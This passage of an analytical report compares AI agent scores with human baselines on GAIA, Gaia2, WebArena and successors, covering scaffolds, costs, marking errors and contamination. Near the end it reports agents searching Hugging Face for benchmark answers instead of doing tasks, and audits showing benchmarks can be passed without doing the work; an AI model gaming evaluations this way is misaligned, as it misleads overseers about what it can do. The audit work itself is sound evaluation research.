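Ensembles have narrowly passed the human baseline on the test set. Alibaba Cloud promoted its 92.36% as matching human experts, although the people who set the 92% baseline were not answering as experts. The June entry scored 97.85% at Level 1, 91.82% at Level 2 and 87.76% at Level 3. Nearly all of its lead over people comes from Level 1. Subtracting the public questions leaves 159 in the test set at Level 2 and 49 at Level 3, so one more mistake at either level would have put the ensemble below people there.

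Even the overall lead of about 1.4 points could be luck. With roughly 300 questions, chance typically moves a score by about a point and a half. The leaderboard also shows only the best run, and developers submit one version after another. JoinAI, for example, went from 86.71% to 89.04%, 90.03% and 90.7% over four versions. These may all be real improvements, but the highest of many scores on the same questions tends to include some good luck. Hugging Face checks the answers without running the agents, and developers don't have to submit a record of the agent's reasoning, so outsiders also have to trust them that nobody helped the agent.

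All single-model results in the table are more than ten points below the human baseline. The gap is widest on the hardest questions, where NIS-Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 65.38% and people scored 87.3%.

The scores developers report for their own agents are also often higher than independent scores, even with the same model. NIS-Agent's developers reported 67.88% on the validation set with GPT-4.1, while the best independent run of that model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard scored 50.3%. The developers didn't necessarily exaggerate, since the runs used different scaffolds and NIS-Agent's may be better.

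Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much the choice of scaffold changes a model's score. Five models attempted the public questions at Levels 1 and 2, three times each, in three scaffolds. One was a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, another made the model write a full plan before using any tools, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the best and worst scaffold at Level 2 was 14 points, or 28 points after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points.

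At Level 2, the most capable of Anthropic's models gained the most from the structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. The plain loop used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so tools may account for some of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which could have changed the results. Still, even a 14-point gap is far larger than the ensembles' lead over people.

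### What a correct answer costs

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project records what runs cost, which Hugging Face doesn't ask developers to report. Its results page, *GAIA Benchmark*, gives costs for 23 runs on the validation set. Claude Opus 4 scored 64.85% for $665.89, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same high setting and in the same scaffold, scored 64.24% for $122.49. Opus 4 therefore cost $543 more and answered one more question correctly, 107 compared with 106. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better at Level 3, with 15 correct out of 26 compared with 11, though a difference of four questions might be luck.

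Some runs were much cheaper still. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58.18% for $73.26. DeepSeek V3 scored 36.36% for $4.97, or about eight cents per correct answer, but answered no Level 3 questions correctly. Paying more didn't always raise accuracy. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 on its high setting cost $1,473.64 and scored 25.45%, slightly worse than a cheaper run without that setting. Across its nine benchmarks, the project found that extra reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

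People took about ten and a half minutes per GAIA question on average, which would cost $3.50 at an illustrative wage of $20 an hour. Claude Opus 4 cost $4.04 per question, so it was more expensive than a person as well as less accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost only 74 cents, but checking its answers can mean redoing much of the research. These comparisons are rough because the project ran each of these agents only once. Prices have probably changed too, since the newest models on the page date from August 2025.

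### What GAIA leaves out, and Gaia2

Mialon and colleagues left actions such as bookings and posts out of GAIA because they didn't want agents to spam real websites. GAIA therefore doesn't test whether an agent can carry out such actions correctly, for example by ordering the right quantity of a product. The questions are also all in English and worded so precisely that the agent never has to ask for clarification.

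Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tried to fill some of these gaps with *Gaia2*, which tests agents on a simulated smartphone. Two of GAIA's creators, Mialon and Thomas Scialom, also worked on it. The phone has 12 apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and taxis, and belongs to one of ten invented people whose contacts, messages and appointments are consistent with one another. People wrote 800 scenarios, and Froger and colleagues added 320 variations with extra difficulties, for a total of 1,120. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) summarises the change from GAIA to Gaia2 as a move from retrieving information to changing the state of the world. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) has since extended the benchmark to other languages.

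The main new feature is that the phone's clock keeps running while the model is working. In one scenario, the agent has to message the colleagues its user is meeting and ask who should order the taxi, then order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. A friend may suggest a different time halfway through a task, or a tool may fail at random. Some instructions are contradictory or impossible, and the agent is supposed to notice this and ask.

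A program marks each run by comparing every action that changes something with a list of the changes the task requires. The agent can read any number of emails or calendar entries, since reading changes nothing. Tool names and identification numbers must match exactly, while a language model judges the wording of messages. The program also checks the timing of the actions and whether their order makes sense. When people marked 450 runs by hand, the program's verdicts matched theirs 98% of the time. A language model judging the runs on its own matched them only 72% of the time, and barely half of the runs it passed should have passed.

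Froger and colleagues ran every model in the same simple scaffold, three times per scenario. The table shows the two best results.

| Type of task | What the agent has to do | GPT-5 (high) | Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Find and combine information on the phone | 79.6% | 60.6% |
| Execution | Make a series of changes in the right order | 69.2% | 62.1% |
| Ambiguity | Notice an unclear or impossible request and ask | 51.9% | 27.3% |
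| Adaptability | Respond to events during the task | 40.4% | 42.1% |
| Noise | Cope with failing tools and irrelevant events | 35.4% | 31.2% |
| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents that control the apps | 17.9% | 32.5% |
| Time | Act before a deadline | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| Average | | 42.1% | 37.8% |

Each model scored highest on either Search, the type most like GAIA, or Execution, which also requires the agent to make changes but adds no surprises. Both did much worse when the situation changed or the instructions were unclear. This is some evidence against treating a high GAIA score as a sign of general competence. GPT-5 is part of the ensemble that leads GAIA's test set, yet on its own it failed more than half of these tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the ensemble also had other models and probably a more elaborate scaffold.

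GPT-5 scored zero on the Time tasks mostly because it was too slow. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was thinking, its score on those tasks rose to 34.4%, which would lift its average to about 47%. With less reasoning, it was faster and met a few more deadlines, but its average fell to 18.2% on the lowest setting. An employer would face much the same tradeoff between speed and accuracy.

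Gaia2 has no human baseline comparable to GAIA's 92%. Froger and colleagues state that an average annotator can solve every task, though more slowly than any of the models, partly because the interface was unfamiliar to the annotators. Every entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* dates from September 2025, so 42.1% is a poor guide to what agents can do a year later.

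## Controlled tests: WebArena's tasks on simulated websites

Zhou and colleagues released WebArena in July 2023 with its own websites, so its tasks can include the purchases and posts that GAIA leaves out. Anyone can run these sites on a private computer and let an agent buy, delete or publish anything on them. Restarting a site from its original copy takes a minute at most, so each agent can start with the same products, posts and orders.

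### The websites and the tasks

To decide which kinds of site to copy, the researchers looked through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and picked the four most prominent. They built one site of each kind from open-source software and filled most of them with data from the real web.

| Site | Real equivalent | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Amazon or eBay | About 90,000 products, and a customer account with more than 35 past orders |
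| Forum | Reddit | 95 sections with 127,390 posts |
| Software projects | GitLab | 300 projects and more than 1,000 contributors' accounts |
| Shop management | The pages where a shop's owner edits products and reads sales reports | Sample data, and an account with the owner's full rights |

Agents can also use a map of the north-eastern United States, a copy of English Wikipedia, a calculator and a scratchpad. They start each task already logged in.

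Zhou and colleagues wrote 241 templates with blanks to fill in, which produced 812 tasks. Some ask for information, such as when the customer last bought shampoo. Others require the agent to reach a particular page or to change something, for example by editing a product. The published percentages imply that 36 tasks are impossible. One of these asks for the shop's phone number, which the shop doesn't publish, so the correct response is "N/A".

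WebArena's 812 tasks are weaker evidence than 812 unrelated tasks would be, because tasks from the same template resemble one another. They can still differ considerably in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" means copying one software project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook", from the same template, means finding and copying all of Facebook's projects. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 completed every version of the task for only four of the 61 templates they examined.

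### One task, from instruction to verdict

At each turn, the agent receives the address and content of the current page. The content can be a screenshot, the page's code or an accessibility tree, which is a compact text list of the page's elements. In the tree, a button might appear as "[1757] button 'Add to Cart'", and the agent presses it by writing "click [1757]". The agent can also type, scroll, press keys, switch between tabs and go straight to an address. It ends the task by writing "stop", followed by an answer if the task needs one. In the 2023 tests, the scaffold cut the agent off after 30 actions, or sooner if it kept repeating an action on an unchanged page.

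One of the published tasks is to post on the forum to ask "whether I need a car in NYC". The paper gives the check for this task but no route, so the button names here are invented:

1. Click "Forums".
2. Click the section called "nyc".
3. Click "New post".
4. Type a title.
5. Type the question.
6. Click "Publish".
7. Write "stop".

A program then finds the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc", which shows that it is in the right section, and that its text contains "a car in NYC". The program doesn't check how the agent reached the section, so an agent that went straight to its address would also pass. An agent would fail if it filled in the form correctly but never clicked "Publish", or if it asked "Do I need a car in New York?", although most people would probably accept that wording. Doubts about WebArena's marking led other researchers to produce WebArena-Verified,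 which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes as a version with audited tasks and reference answers.

When a task asks for information, the marking depends on the kind of answer. If the answer is a customer's name, the agent's text must match it exactly. If it is a name and an email address, both must appear somewhere in the text. When an answer can be written in several ways, such as "2h58min" or "2:58", GPT-4 judges whether the agent's version means the same as the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of GPT-4's judgements by hand and agreed with 39.

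The forum task takes six browser actions, not counting "stop", so it just passes a threshold of more than five steps. An agent that goes straight to the section's address needs only five. The rules for writing tasks excluded those that take one or two actions but allowed those that take three to five. Zhou and colleagues also describe a much longer task, planning a tour of Pittsburgh's art museums, in which the agent finds the museums on Wikipedia, locates each of them on the map, and writes the route into a file in a software project. A WebArena score therefore combines tasks on both sides of the threshold. A forecaster who wants only the longer ones would have to record human solutions and select tasks by the number of steps in them.

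### The people behind the 78.24%

The human baseline comes from five computer science graduate students. Zhou and colleagues picked one task from each of 170 templates and shared them among the students, who took an average of 110 seconds per task. The published success rates correspond to 59 of the 79 tasks that asked for information (74.68%) and 74 of the other 91 (81.32%), or 133 of 170 overall.

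About half of the 37 failures were slips. For example, a student gave a distance when the task asked for a travel time, gave a customer's name but forgot the email address, or filled in only part of a product form. In the other half, the student took the wrong approach entirely.

The baseline therefore sets a fairly low standard of care. Someone who was paid and had time to check their work would probably avoid many of the slips. In another respect the baseline may be too demanding, because the students knew more about software than most people do. Some tasks involve merge requests (proposals to add changes to a software project), and Zhou and colleagues concede that an average user may not know what these are. For forecasting economic use, the low standard of care is probably the bigger problem, because an agent could match the students and still be well short of the 95% or so that Su thinks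 many uses of an unattended agent require.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

GPT-4 completed 117 of the 812 tasks (14.41%), but only after one sentence was removed from its instructions. That sentence told the agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and it led GPT-4 to give up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Without it, GPT-4 recognised 12 fewer impossible tasks but completed 34 more possible ones, which raised its score from 11.70%. The students had also received this instruction, and they recognised every impossible task they were given.

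The table shows the main advances since then. The final score comes from *cotomi Act* (2026), by Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues at the Japanese company NEC. The scores between GPT-4's and that one come from Steel.dev.

| Date | Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | 14.41% |
| April 2024 | SteP | 33.5% |
| August 2024 | Jace.AI | 57.1% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | 58.1% |
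| February 2025 | IBM CUGA | 61.7% |
| October 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | 68.0% |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | 71.6% |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | 74.3% |
| May 2026 | cotomi Act | 75.7% |

Scores rose by about 43 points in the first 13 months and by about 19 points in the next 21. If the early trend had continued, agents would have outscored the students early in 2025. The Metaculus question on WebArena resolved at 57.1%, which matches Jace.AI's score.

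Developers reported most of these results themselves, and they didn't all calculate success rates the same way. WebTactix completed 594 tasks, but its 74.3% success rate excludes 13 tasks that its developers marked as not applicable. Its success rate on all 812 tasks was 73.2%.

Smaller models now score about as well as the best agents of 2024. Steel.dev lists *WebChallenger* (2026) at 56.3% on all 812 tasks, within a point of Jace.AI's score, which was the highest less than two years earlier. Anyone can download WebChallenger's main model, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and is small by current standards.

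### Did cotomi Act beat people?

Oyamada and colleagues claim a success rate of 80.4%, above the human rate of 78.24%. Their figure covers only the tasks from the human study, which they count as 179, although the original paper describes 170. The agent's lead of 2.2 points amounts to about four tasks. Chance alone typically moves a score on 179 tasks by about three points, so this lead is weak evidence that the agent is better than the students.

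Comparing agents with people on the same tasks is still an improvement on most earlier reports. The human study's tasks seem somewhat easier than WebArena as a whole, since all four agents scored on both did better on the study's tasks.

| Agent | All 812 tasks | Tasks from the human study |
|---|---|---|
| SteP | 33.5% | 40.8% |
| IBM CUGA | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| OpAgent | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| cotomi Act | 75.7% | 80.4% |

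The usual comparison of an agent's score on all 812 tasks with the students' 78.24% therefore slightly understates how well agents perform relative to people. OpAgent is almost seven points behind the students in that comparison, but only about three points behind on the tasks the students attempted.

According to Oyamada and colleagues, the developers of SteP, Operator, CUGA and OpAgent all gave their agents hints about WebArena's sites, such as where to find things and how the menus work. cotomi Act received only clarifications about answer format, so its score is better evidence of how agents perform without such help than the earlier records were.

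The agent also used extra computation. At each step, the model proposed several actions, usually no more than five, and the scaffold carried out the one with the most votes. If an instruction contained several independent goals, the scaffold divided them among copies of the agent working in parallel. Without these two methods, the agent scored 76.5% on the students' tasks, slightly below people. The voting took place before each action, and the paper describes no second attempts at whole tasks, so the result fits the usual rule of one attempt per task.

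The marking differed as well. Oyamada and colleagues found that WebArena's automatic marking was wrong on a non-trivial share of tasks, so three people checked every verdict on their agent by hand. They compared the corrected score with the students' original result from 2023. Hand-checking could have raised or lowered the agent's score, and the gap is only four tasks, so the difference in marking could matter.

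The cotomi Act experiments also show how much the scaffold contributes. On 82 tasks from WebArena-Verified, Google's Gemma-4-31B succeeded 40.6% of the time when it saw only the page's full accessibility tree. Adding a text description of what had changed since the last action, such as a new "Submit" button, raised the success rate to 53.3%. Showing the model only the visible part of the page, unless it asked for more, cut the average time per task from 471 seconds to 184 with similar accuracy. This was still slower than the students' average of 110 seconds, though the students worked on a different selection of tasks.

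### Do the scores carry over to other websites?

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) cites the rise in WebArena scores to support its claim that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate any interaction a human can have with a computer. The scores support this only if agents do about as well on other websites as on WebArena's. But developers have had years to study WebArena's sites, and several gave their agents notes about them.

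Hsu, Yam and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores on *WebDS*, a benchmark of 870 data-science tasks on 29 websites, including government data portals and news sites. GPT-4o with the AgentOccam scaffold scored 45.7% on WebArena but 4.8% on WebDS. Another scaffold, Browser Use, scored 81.1% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites, but 13.2% on WebDS, where that was the best result. People succeeded about 90% of the time.

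The AgentOccam comparison may involve two different systems. Steel.dev attributes the 45.7% to a version of AgentOccam that ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, and also used that model to judge which action to take. Any difference between the systems probably explains little of such a large drop, but the model and scaffold may have changed along with the sites and tasks.

WebDS includes data analysis of a kind that WebArena hardly tests. One task requires the agent to count how often each person's name appears in the New York Times between two dates, then calculate the average and standard deviation. Another involves calculating illness rates from a file of public health data and posting the result on Reddit. But one of the simpler tasks, deleting a review by "scammer Yoke", is nearly identical to a task in WebArena. Hsu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents that repeated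 themselves, took shortcuts or mishandled information that conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, and an agent could make any of these mistakes on a familiar site.

GPT-4o was released in May 2024, so the 4.8% is also a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

Other tests change both the sites and the tasks. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Tianci Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. According to Oyamada and colleagues' summary, most agents levelled off well below human performance. Live sites make the test more realistic, but they change without notice, so an agent's score may fall from one year to the next because a shop has redesigned its checkout. *WebArena-Infinity* (Zhou, 2026) used controlled sites instead, with agents generating ten new ones from materials such as user manuals, for a total of 1,260 tasks. Agents scored notably lower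 on these tasks than on hand-built benchmarks.

### WebArena-Pro

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test with 300 tasks on 20 simulated sites. The sites imitate services such as Slack, Spotify, Figma and Airbnb, and 79 of the tasks require the agent to use audio or video. Each task has its own template, and every site returns to its original state before the next task begins.

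In the version of *WebArena-Pro* presented at the 2026 ICML conference, the best agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored 37.0%. In a later version, two agents share the best score of 62.3%: OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. Both scaffolds were designed for programming and give the model a terminal and file tools as well as a browser. The scaffold again made a large difference, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 29.3% in a general-purpose browser scaffold and 48.0% in OpenCode, another programming scaffold.

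No agent in the main results has a published score on the original WebArena. The closest comparison is Claude Code, which scored 68.0% on it in October 2025 with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an extra tool for finding things on the screen. With the newer Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code scored about six points lower on WebArena-Pro, so better models have evidently not made up for whatever makes the new benchmark harder.

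Part of the extra difficulty is deliberate. Kerboua and colleagues ran an agent on every candidate task and discarded those it solved on the first attempt. If, hypothetically, they had discarded half of 600 tasks this way, an agent that could do all the discarded tasks and scored 62.3% on the rest would have scored about 81% overall. WebArena-Pro scores therefore probably understate how often an agent would succeed on an ordinary selection of such tasks. The main results also include no human baseline, so it is unclear how far 62.3% is from human level.

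Across five agents in programming scaffolds, 375 of the 633 failed runs (59%) had done part of the job, meeting at least one of the task's criteria. In one run, Codex wrote six files that the user wanted in an online folder but left one of them on its own computer, though it reported in its final answer that a file was missing. In another, an agent collected the details for a sales order from two other sites and filled in the order, but reached the 50-action limit before saving it. An employer might find such failures more troublesome than a refusal, because somebody has to discover what is missing.

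Codex and Claude Code scored the same, but Codex cost $166 for the 300 tasks, or about $0.89 per completed task, while Claude Code cost $386, or about $2.06 per completed task. These figures exclude the cost of running the websites and checking the work.

### Harder tasks or unfamiliar sites?

Separating these causes requires a test that changes one and keeps the other fixed. WebArena-Pro allows an approximate test of the effect of difficulty, because Kerboua and colleagues also made a development set of 100 easier tasks in the same six categories of website. The table shows the four models that did best on it, all run in the same general-purpose scaffold.

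| Model | Easier tasks | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 75.0% | 23.7% |
| Gemma4 31B | 74.0% | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.0% | 25.3% |

Scores fell by 44 to 51 points although the kinds of site stayed the same. Unfamiliar sites alone evidently don't stop agents from doing simple tasks. Task length seems to account for some of the fall. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 224 of the main tasks, and in 155 of those runs it used up all 50 actions. Tasks that involve several sites are also harder. Codex completed 67.2% of single-site tasks but 52.1% of those that required it to move between sites, such as reading a support ticket on one and summarising it on another.

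Moving to a new kind of site doesn't always lower an agent's score. *WebChallenger* lists Agent-as-Annotators, an agent based on a nine-billion-parameter model, at 41.5% on WebArena and 51.5% on the first level of WorkArena, a set of tasks in office software. The WorkArena tasks may be easier, which again suggests that comparisons between benchmarks depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

Familiarity with the tasks also matters. Oyamada and colleagues kept the WorkArena tasks the same but turned successful runs into short written procedures that the agent, cotomi Act, could look up. The procedure for ordering a laptop, for instance, lists which menu to open, which category to select and where to find the request number afterwards. The agent completed 75.0% of the catalogue-ordering tasks before it had any procedures for them and 99.2% afterwards. The gain across all the WorkArena tasks was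 smaller, at most about 10 points from a starting point of 51%.

These notes explained both how to use the site and how to do nearly the same task, so the experiment probably overstates the value of knowing the site alone. It also shows how an agent's value could vary between users. A company whose staff place orders through the same system every day could write the notes once and reuse them, but a shopper who sends an agent to a different shop each week would have no such notes to give it.

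## Audits: how often the two benchmarks score agents wrongly

The best agents score within a few points of the students who set WebArena's human baseline, so small marking errors could determine which group is ahead. A marking program can lower an agent's score by failing a task it did (a wrong fail) or raise it by passing one it didn't do (a wrong pass). Most audits look for only one of these, usually wrong fails, by rereading failed runs. GAIA's short answers are easier to mark, and the bigger concern there is that an agent may have found the answer without doing the research.

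### Correct work that failed

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Of the 23 runs from WebArena, five (21.7%) had been wrongly scored as failures. In one of these, the agent had to look through the top ten posts in the forum's books section and list those that recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the scoring program rejected the list.

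Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all the runs on which the models disagreed. On those 104 runs, the most lenient reviewer considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and the most critical 20.2%, counting broken tasks as well as marking errors. Without screenshots, one model found eight wrong fail verdicts instead of 14, so an audit based on text logs alone would probably miss many. The sample of 23 runs is also very small, and five out of 23 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 42%.

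A larger audit points to the lower end of that range. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena in four setups. Human reviewers checked the 468 failures and found that 47 of them (10%) should have been scored as successes. They changed a verdict only if the website, the screenshots or the final answer showed that the agent had done the task, and they ignored the agent's own claims of success. For example, one agent entered the dates for a February sales report but never ran the report, so the reviewers still counted the attempt as a failure.

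The setups differed in how many actions the agent could take and whether it had a written guide to the procedure.

| Setup | Passes, original marking | Passes, after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guide | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| 15 actions, guide | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| 25 actions, no guide | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| 25 actions, guide | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

Marking errors can distort comparisons as well as individual scores. Under the original marking, the agent without a guide appeared to complete six fewer tasks when allowed ten more actions. After the review, the difference was one task. A reader of the original scores might have concluded that long runs confuse the agent, when most of the apparent drop came from the marking.

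*WebChoreArena* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to WebArena, looked for faults in WebArena's tasks instead of in the runs. It reports that three agents all failed the same 229 of 684 tasks, excluding map tasks. On inspection, about 134 of the 229 were faulty. In 75, the task or its reference answer was wrong or ambiguous, and in 59 the marking method was unsuitable. Those 134 tasks are about 20% of the 684, so the researchers expected scores to level off at around 80%.

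If that is right, wrong fails make up a larger share of failures as agents improve. Suppose such faults make 20 of every 100 tasks impossible to pass. They would then account for 20 of the 60 failures of an agent that scores 40, and 20 of the 25 failures of an agent that scores 75. The agents in Gan and colleagues' audit scored below 40% even after correction, so the 10% rate could be too low for the best agents of 2026.

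But the 80% ceiling is probably too low. An agent can sometimes pass a badly marked task because it happens to phrase its answer as expected. The students' results also suggest this. If a fifth of their 170 tasks had been impossible to pass, about 34 of their 37 failures would have been due to the benchmark, but Zhou and colleagues attributed about half of the failures to slips and the rest to a wrong approach.

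### Wrong answers that passed

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten benchmarks and found that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2%. Daniel Kang, a co-author, describes the error as absolute in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, so these are percentage points, though he gives the lower end as 1.6. An agent that deserves 70% might therefore score as high as 75.2%. Neither the paper's summary of this finding nor its WebArena case study gives the number of runs behind it, so the range is hard to compare with the other audits.

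One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the language model that judges such answers accepted it. Some of WebArena's other checks only look for the right text somewhere in the answer, so an agent can pass even if it adds incorrect information.

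The judge also accepted empty replies to impossible tasks, whose correct answer is "N/A". An agent that did nothing would pass those tasks, about 4.4% of the benchmark. A good agent gains less from this error because it would have recognised many of them as impossible anyway.

Zhu and colleagues criticise WebArena for using a language model as a judge without validating it, but in their own checklist they credit WebArena's creators with checking the judge's accuracy. That check was not very thorough, as it covered only 40 judgements. It found one error, which is compatible with a true error rate as high as 13%.

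Using their checklist, Zhu and colleagues also fault WebArena for checking only the change that the task asked for. An agent that ordered the right kettle but deleted the customer's saved addresses would pass. They don't estimate how often agents do such damage. It may be rare, but it could be the most expensive kind of wrong pass for an employer.

### WebArena-Verified and other repairs

Developers have been repairing WebArena's scoring for years, each in their own way. *AgentOccam* (2024) changed the checks on tasks with wrong reference answers or unsuitable matching rules. It left some questionable tasks alone, such as one to "draft" an email to the shop's owner, where it is unclear whether the agent should send it. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 tasks and changed how language models judge the answers. These repairs may well be improvements, but as a result, two published WebArena scores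 can be based on different rules.

ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* offers a shared fix for WebArena's scoring errors. The software company kept the original websites and had people review every task, reference answer and scoring check. The agent now fills in a form stating whether the task was to find something, change something or reach a page, whether it succeeded, and what data it found. A program converts dates, currencies and similar values to a standard format before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. Language models no longer judge any answers, and a longer reply no longer passes just because it contains the right text.

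The program also examines a recording of the traffic between the browser and the website, so researchers can rescore old runs after a correction without restarting the sites. The new checks catch some wrong passes too. If a task asks for data and the agent only opens the right page, the original program may pass the agent, but the new one fails it.

*WebArena Verified*, the accompanying conference paper, reports about 11% fewer wrong fails for the one agent tested. Dong and colleagues provide some independent support for checking records instead of wording. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks the records and fields that an agent changed in the office software.

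Anyone reporting a score on WebArena-Verified still needs to say which tasks and which version were used. The conference paper describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, while ServiceNow's documentation gives 258. *Web$hell* (2026) used only 789 of the 812 tasks, because its team could not download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 require. ServiceNow's program records which version of the tasks and marking code it used, so a forecaster can name the version in a question and check it afterwards.

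### Could marking errors hide a win over people?

WebTactix's developers reported a score of 74.3%, leaving 25.7% as failures. If 21.7% of those were wrong fails, as in Dong and colleagues' sample, the corrected score is

74.3% + 0.217 × 25.7% = 79.9%

This is above the students' 78.24%. If the score is instead 5.2 points too high because of wrong passes, the corrected figure is 69.1%, well below the students' score. Both errors can occur together, and the table combines them.

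| Share of failures that are wrong fails | No wrong passes | Wrong passes add 1.4 points | Wrong passes add 5.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 72.9% | 69.1% |
| 10% (Gan and colleagues) | 76.9% | 75.5% | 71.7% |
| 21.7% (Dong and colleagues) | 79.9% | 78.5% | 74.7% |

Only two of the nine figures are above the students' score, and both depend on the 21.7%. Even with no wrong passes, WebTactix would match the students only if about 15% of its failures were wrong fails. With the highest estimates of both errors, its score barely changes because the corrections almost cancel out.

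The 21.7% comes from only 23 failures. Its plausible range is 10% to 42%, which would put the corrected score between 77% and 85%. Those failures also came from other agents, and the rate for WebTactix may be different. It may be lower if WebTactix formats its answers better, or higher if WebTactix has so few real failures left that faulty tasks make up a larger share.

The students' score may contain the same errors. If 21.7% of their failures were also wrong fails, their score would rise from 78.2% to 83.0%, still three points ahead of WebTactix. Correcting the same share of failures on both sides shrinks the gap but can never change the order. Wrong fails can therefore hide a win for the agent only if they make up a larger share of the agent's failures than of the students'.

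The scoring may wrongly fail agents more often than students. *WebChoreArena* mentions tasks that require an exact match but never tell the agent to return only the answer, so an agent that adds a sentence of context fails, while a student who types just the number passes. To find out whether this happens often enough to matter, someone would have to review both sets of answers by the same rules. NEC's comparison of cotomi Act with the students corrected only the verdicts on the agent's answers, so it doesn't settle the question.

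### GAIA and leaked answers

GAIA's marking is harder to fault. Using their checklist, Zhu and colleagues credit GAIA with stating the required answer format and having answers too complex to guess. But none of these audits measured how often GAIA's scoring program rejects correct answers, so its error rate is uncertain.

Some failures on GAIA may be caused by problems with websites. Dong and colleagues checked 23 failures on AssistantBench, which also has agents answer questions by searching live websites, and found that a broken search engine or an "are you human?" test had stopped the agent in five of them. Such failures are poor evidence of how well an agent reasons, but a customer's agent would run into the same obstacles, so whether they should count depends on the purpose of the test.

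Contamination is the more serious problem. It occurs when an agent has had access to the benchmark's questions or answers in a way that lets it skip the work. GAIA's validation answers are public, so a model may have learned some of them in training, and an agent can also come across them while searching. WebArena's testers can prevent agents from finding answers online by cutting off access to the outside web, but GAIA's testers can't, because searching the web is the task. Dong and colleagues recommend recording every source an agent retrieves, so that someone can at least check afterwards whether it found the answers.

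The Holistic Agent Leaderboard used language models to help inspect the logs of its own runs. In some runs, the agent had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. The runs covered nine benchmarks, so this doesn't tell us how many GAIA answers came from such searches, and an agent that looks for the answers may not find them. But it does show that an agent may try this even when its developers only want an honest measurement.

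In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues give GAIA no credit for preventing contamination. This seems too harsh on the test set, because GAIA keeps about 300 answers secret and they credit two other benchmarks for having a private test set. Yet they also credit GAIA with keeping the correct answers out of agents' reach, which seems too generous to the validation set.

Scores alone are a poor way to detect leaks. For example, a hypothetical agent can answer 70% of GAIA's questions by research but finds leaked answers to a fifth of the validation questions. It gets that fifth right and 70% of the rest, so its validation score is 76%. If it scores 70% on the secret test set, the six-point gap is a clue, but chance could easily produce a gap that large with this many questions, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. Logs are better evidence because they can show the agent opening the page with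 the answers.

### Gameable benchmarks and gamed scores

Several audits have shown that agents can get high scores without doing the work. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, without completing any of them. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, slightly more than an agent based on GPT-4o. BenchJack, an audit from May 2026, found that agents could pass most of the benchmarks it tested without doing the tasks.

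These results show that the benchmarks can be gamed, but they aren't evidence that any published score was, because the auditors were deliberately looking for weaknesses. Showing that a particular GAIA or WebArena score was gamed would require the logs of that run, or a rerun in which the agent did much worse once the weakness was fixed. Outsiders often can't check the logs, because Hugging Face doesn't require developers to submit a record of the agent's reasoning.

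A score can also be misleading without anyone cheating. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) uses WebArena as a case study of how developers can take shortcuts, even unintentionally, when a benchmark has no tasks that they haven't seen. For example, several developers gave their agents hints about WebArena's sites. Such hints may help an agent complete more of the tasks, but they make its score a worse guide to how it would do elsewhere. Fixing this takes new tasks or new sites rather than better marking, because the verdicts are already correct.

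The largest gap in the evidence on marking errors concerns passes. Dong et al. and Gan et al. reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise scores. A similar review of passes would not need to be very large. If 5% of an agent's passes were marked wrongly, a random sample of 200 would typically estimate that rate to within about three percentage points.

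## Repeated runs and task length: how reliability is measured

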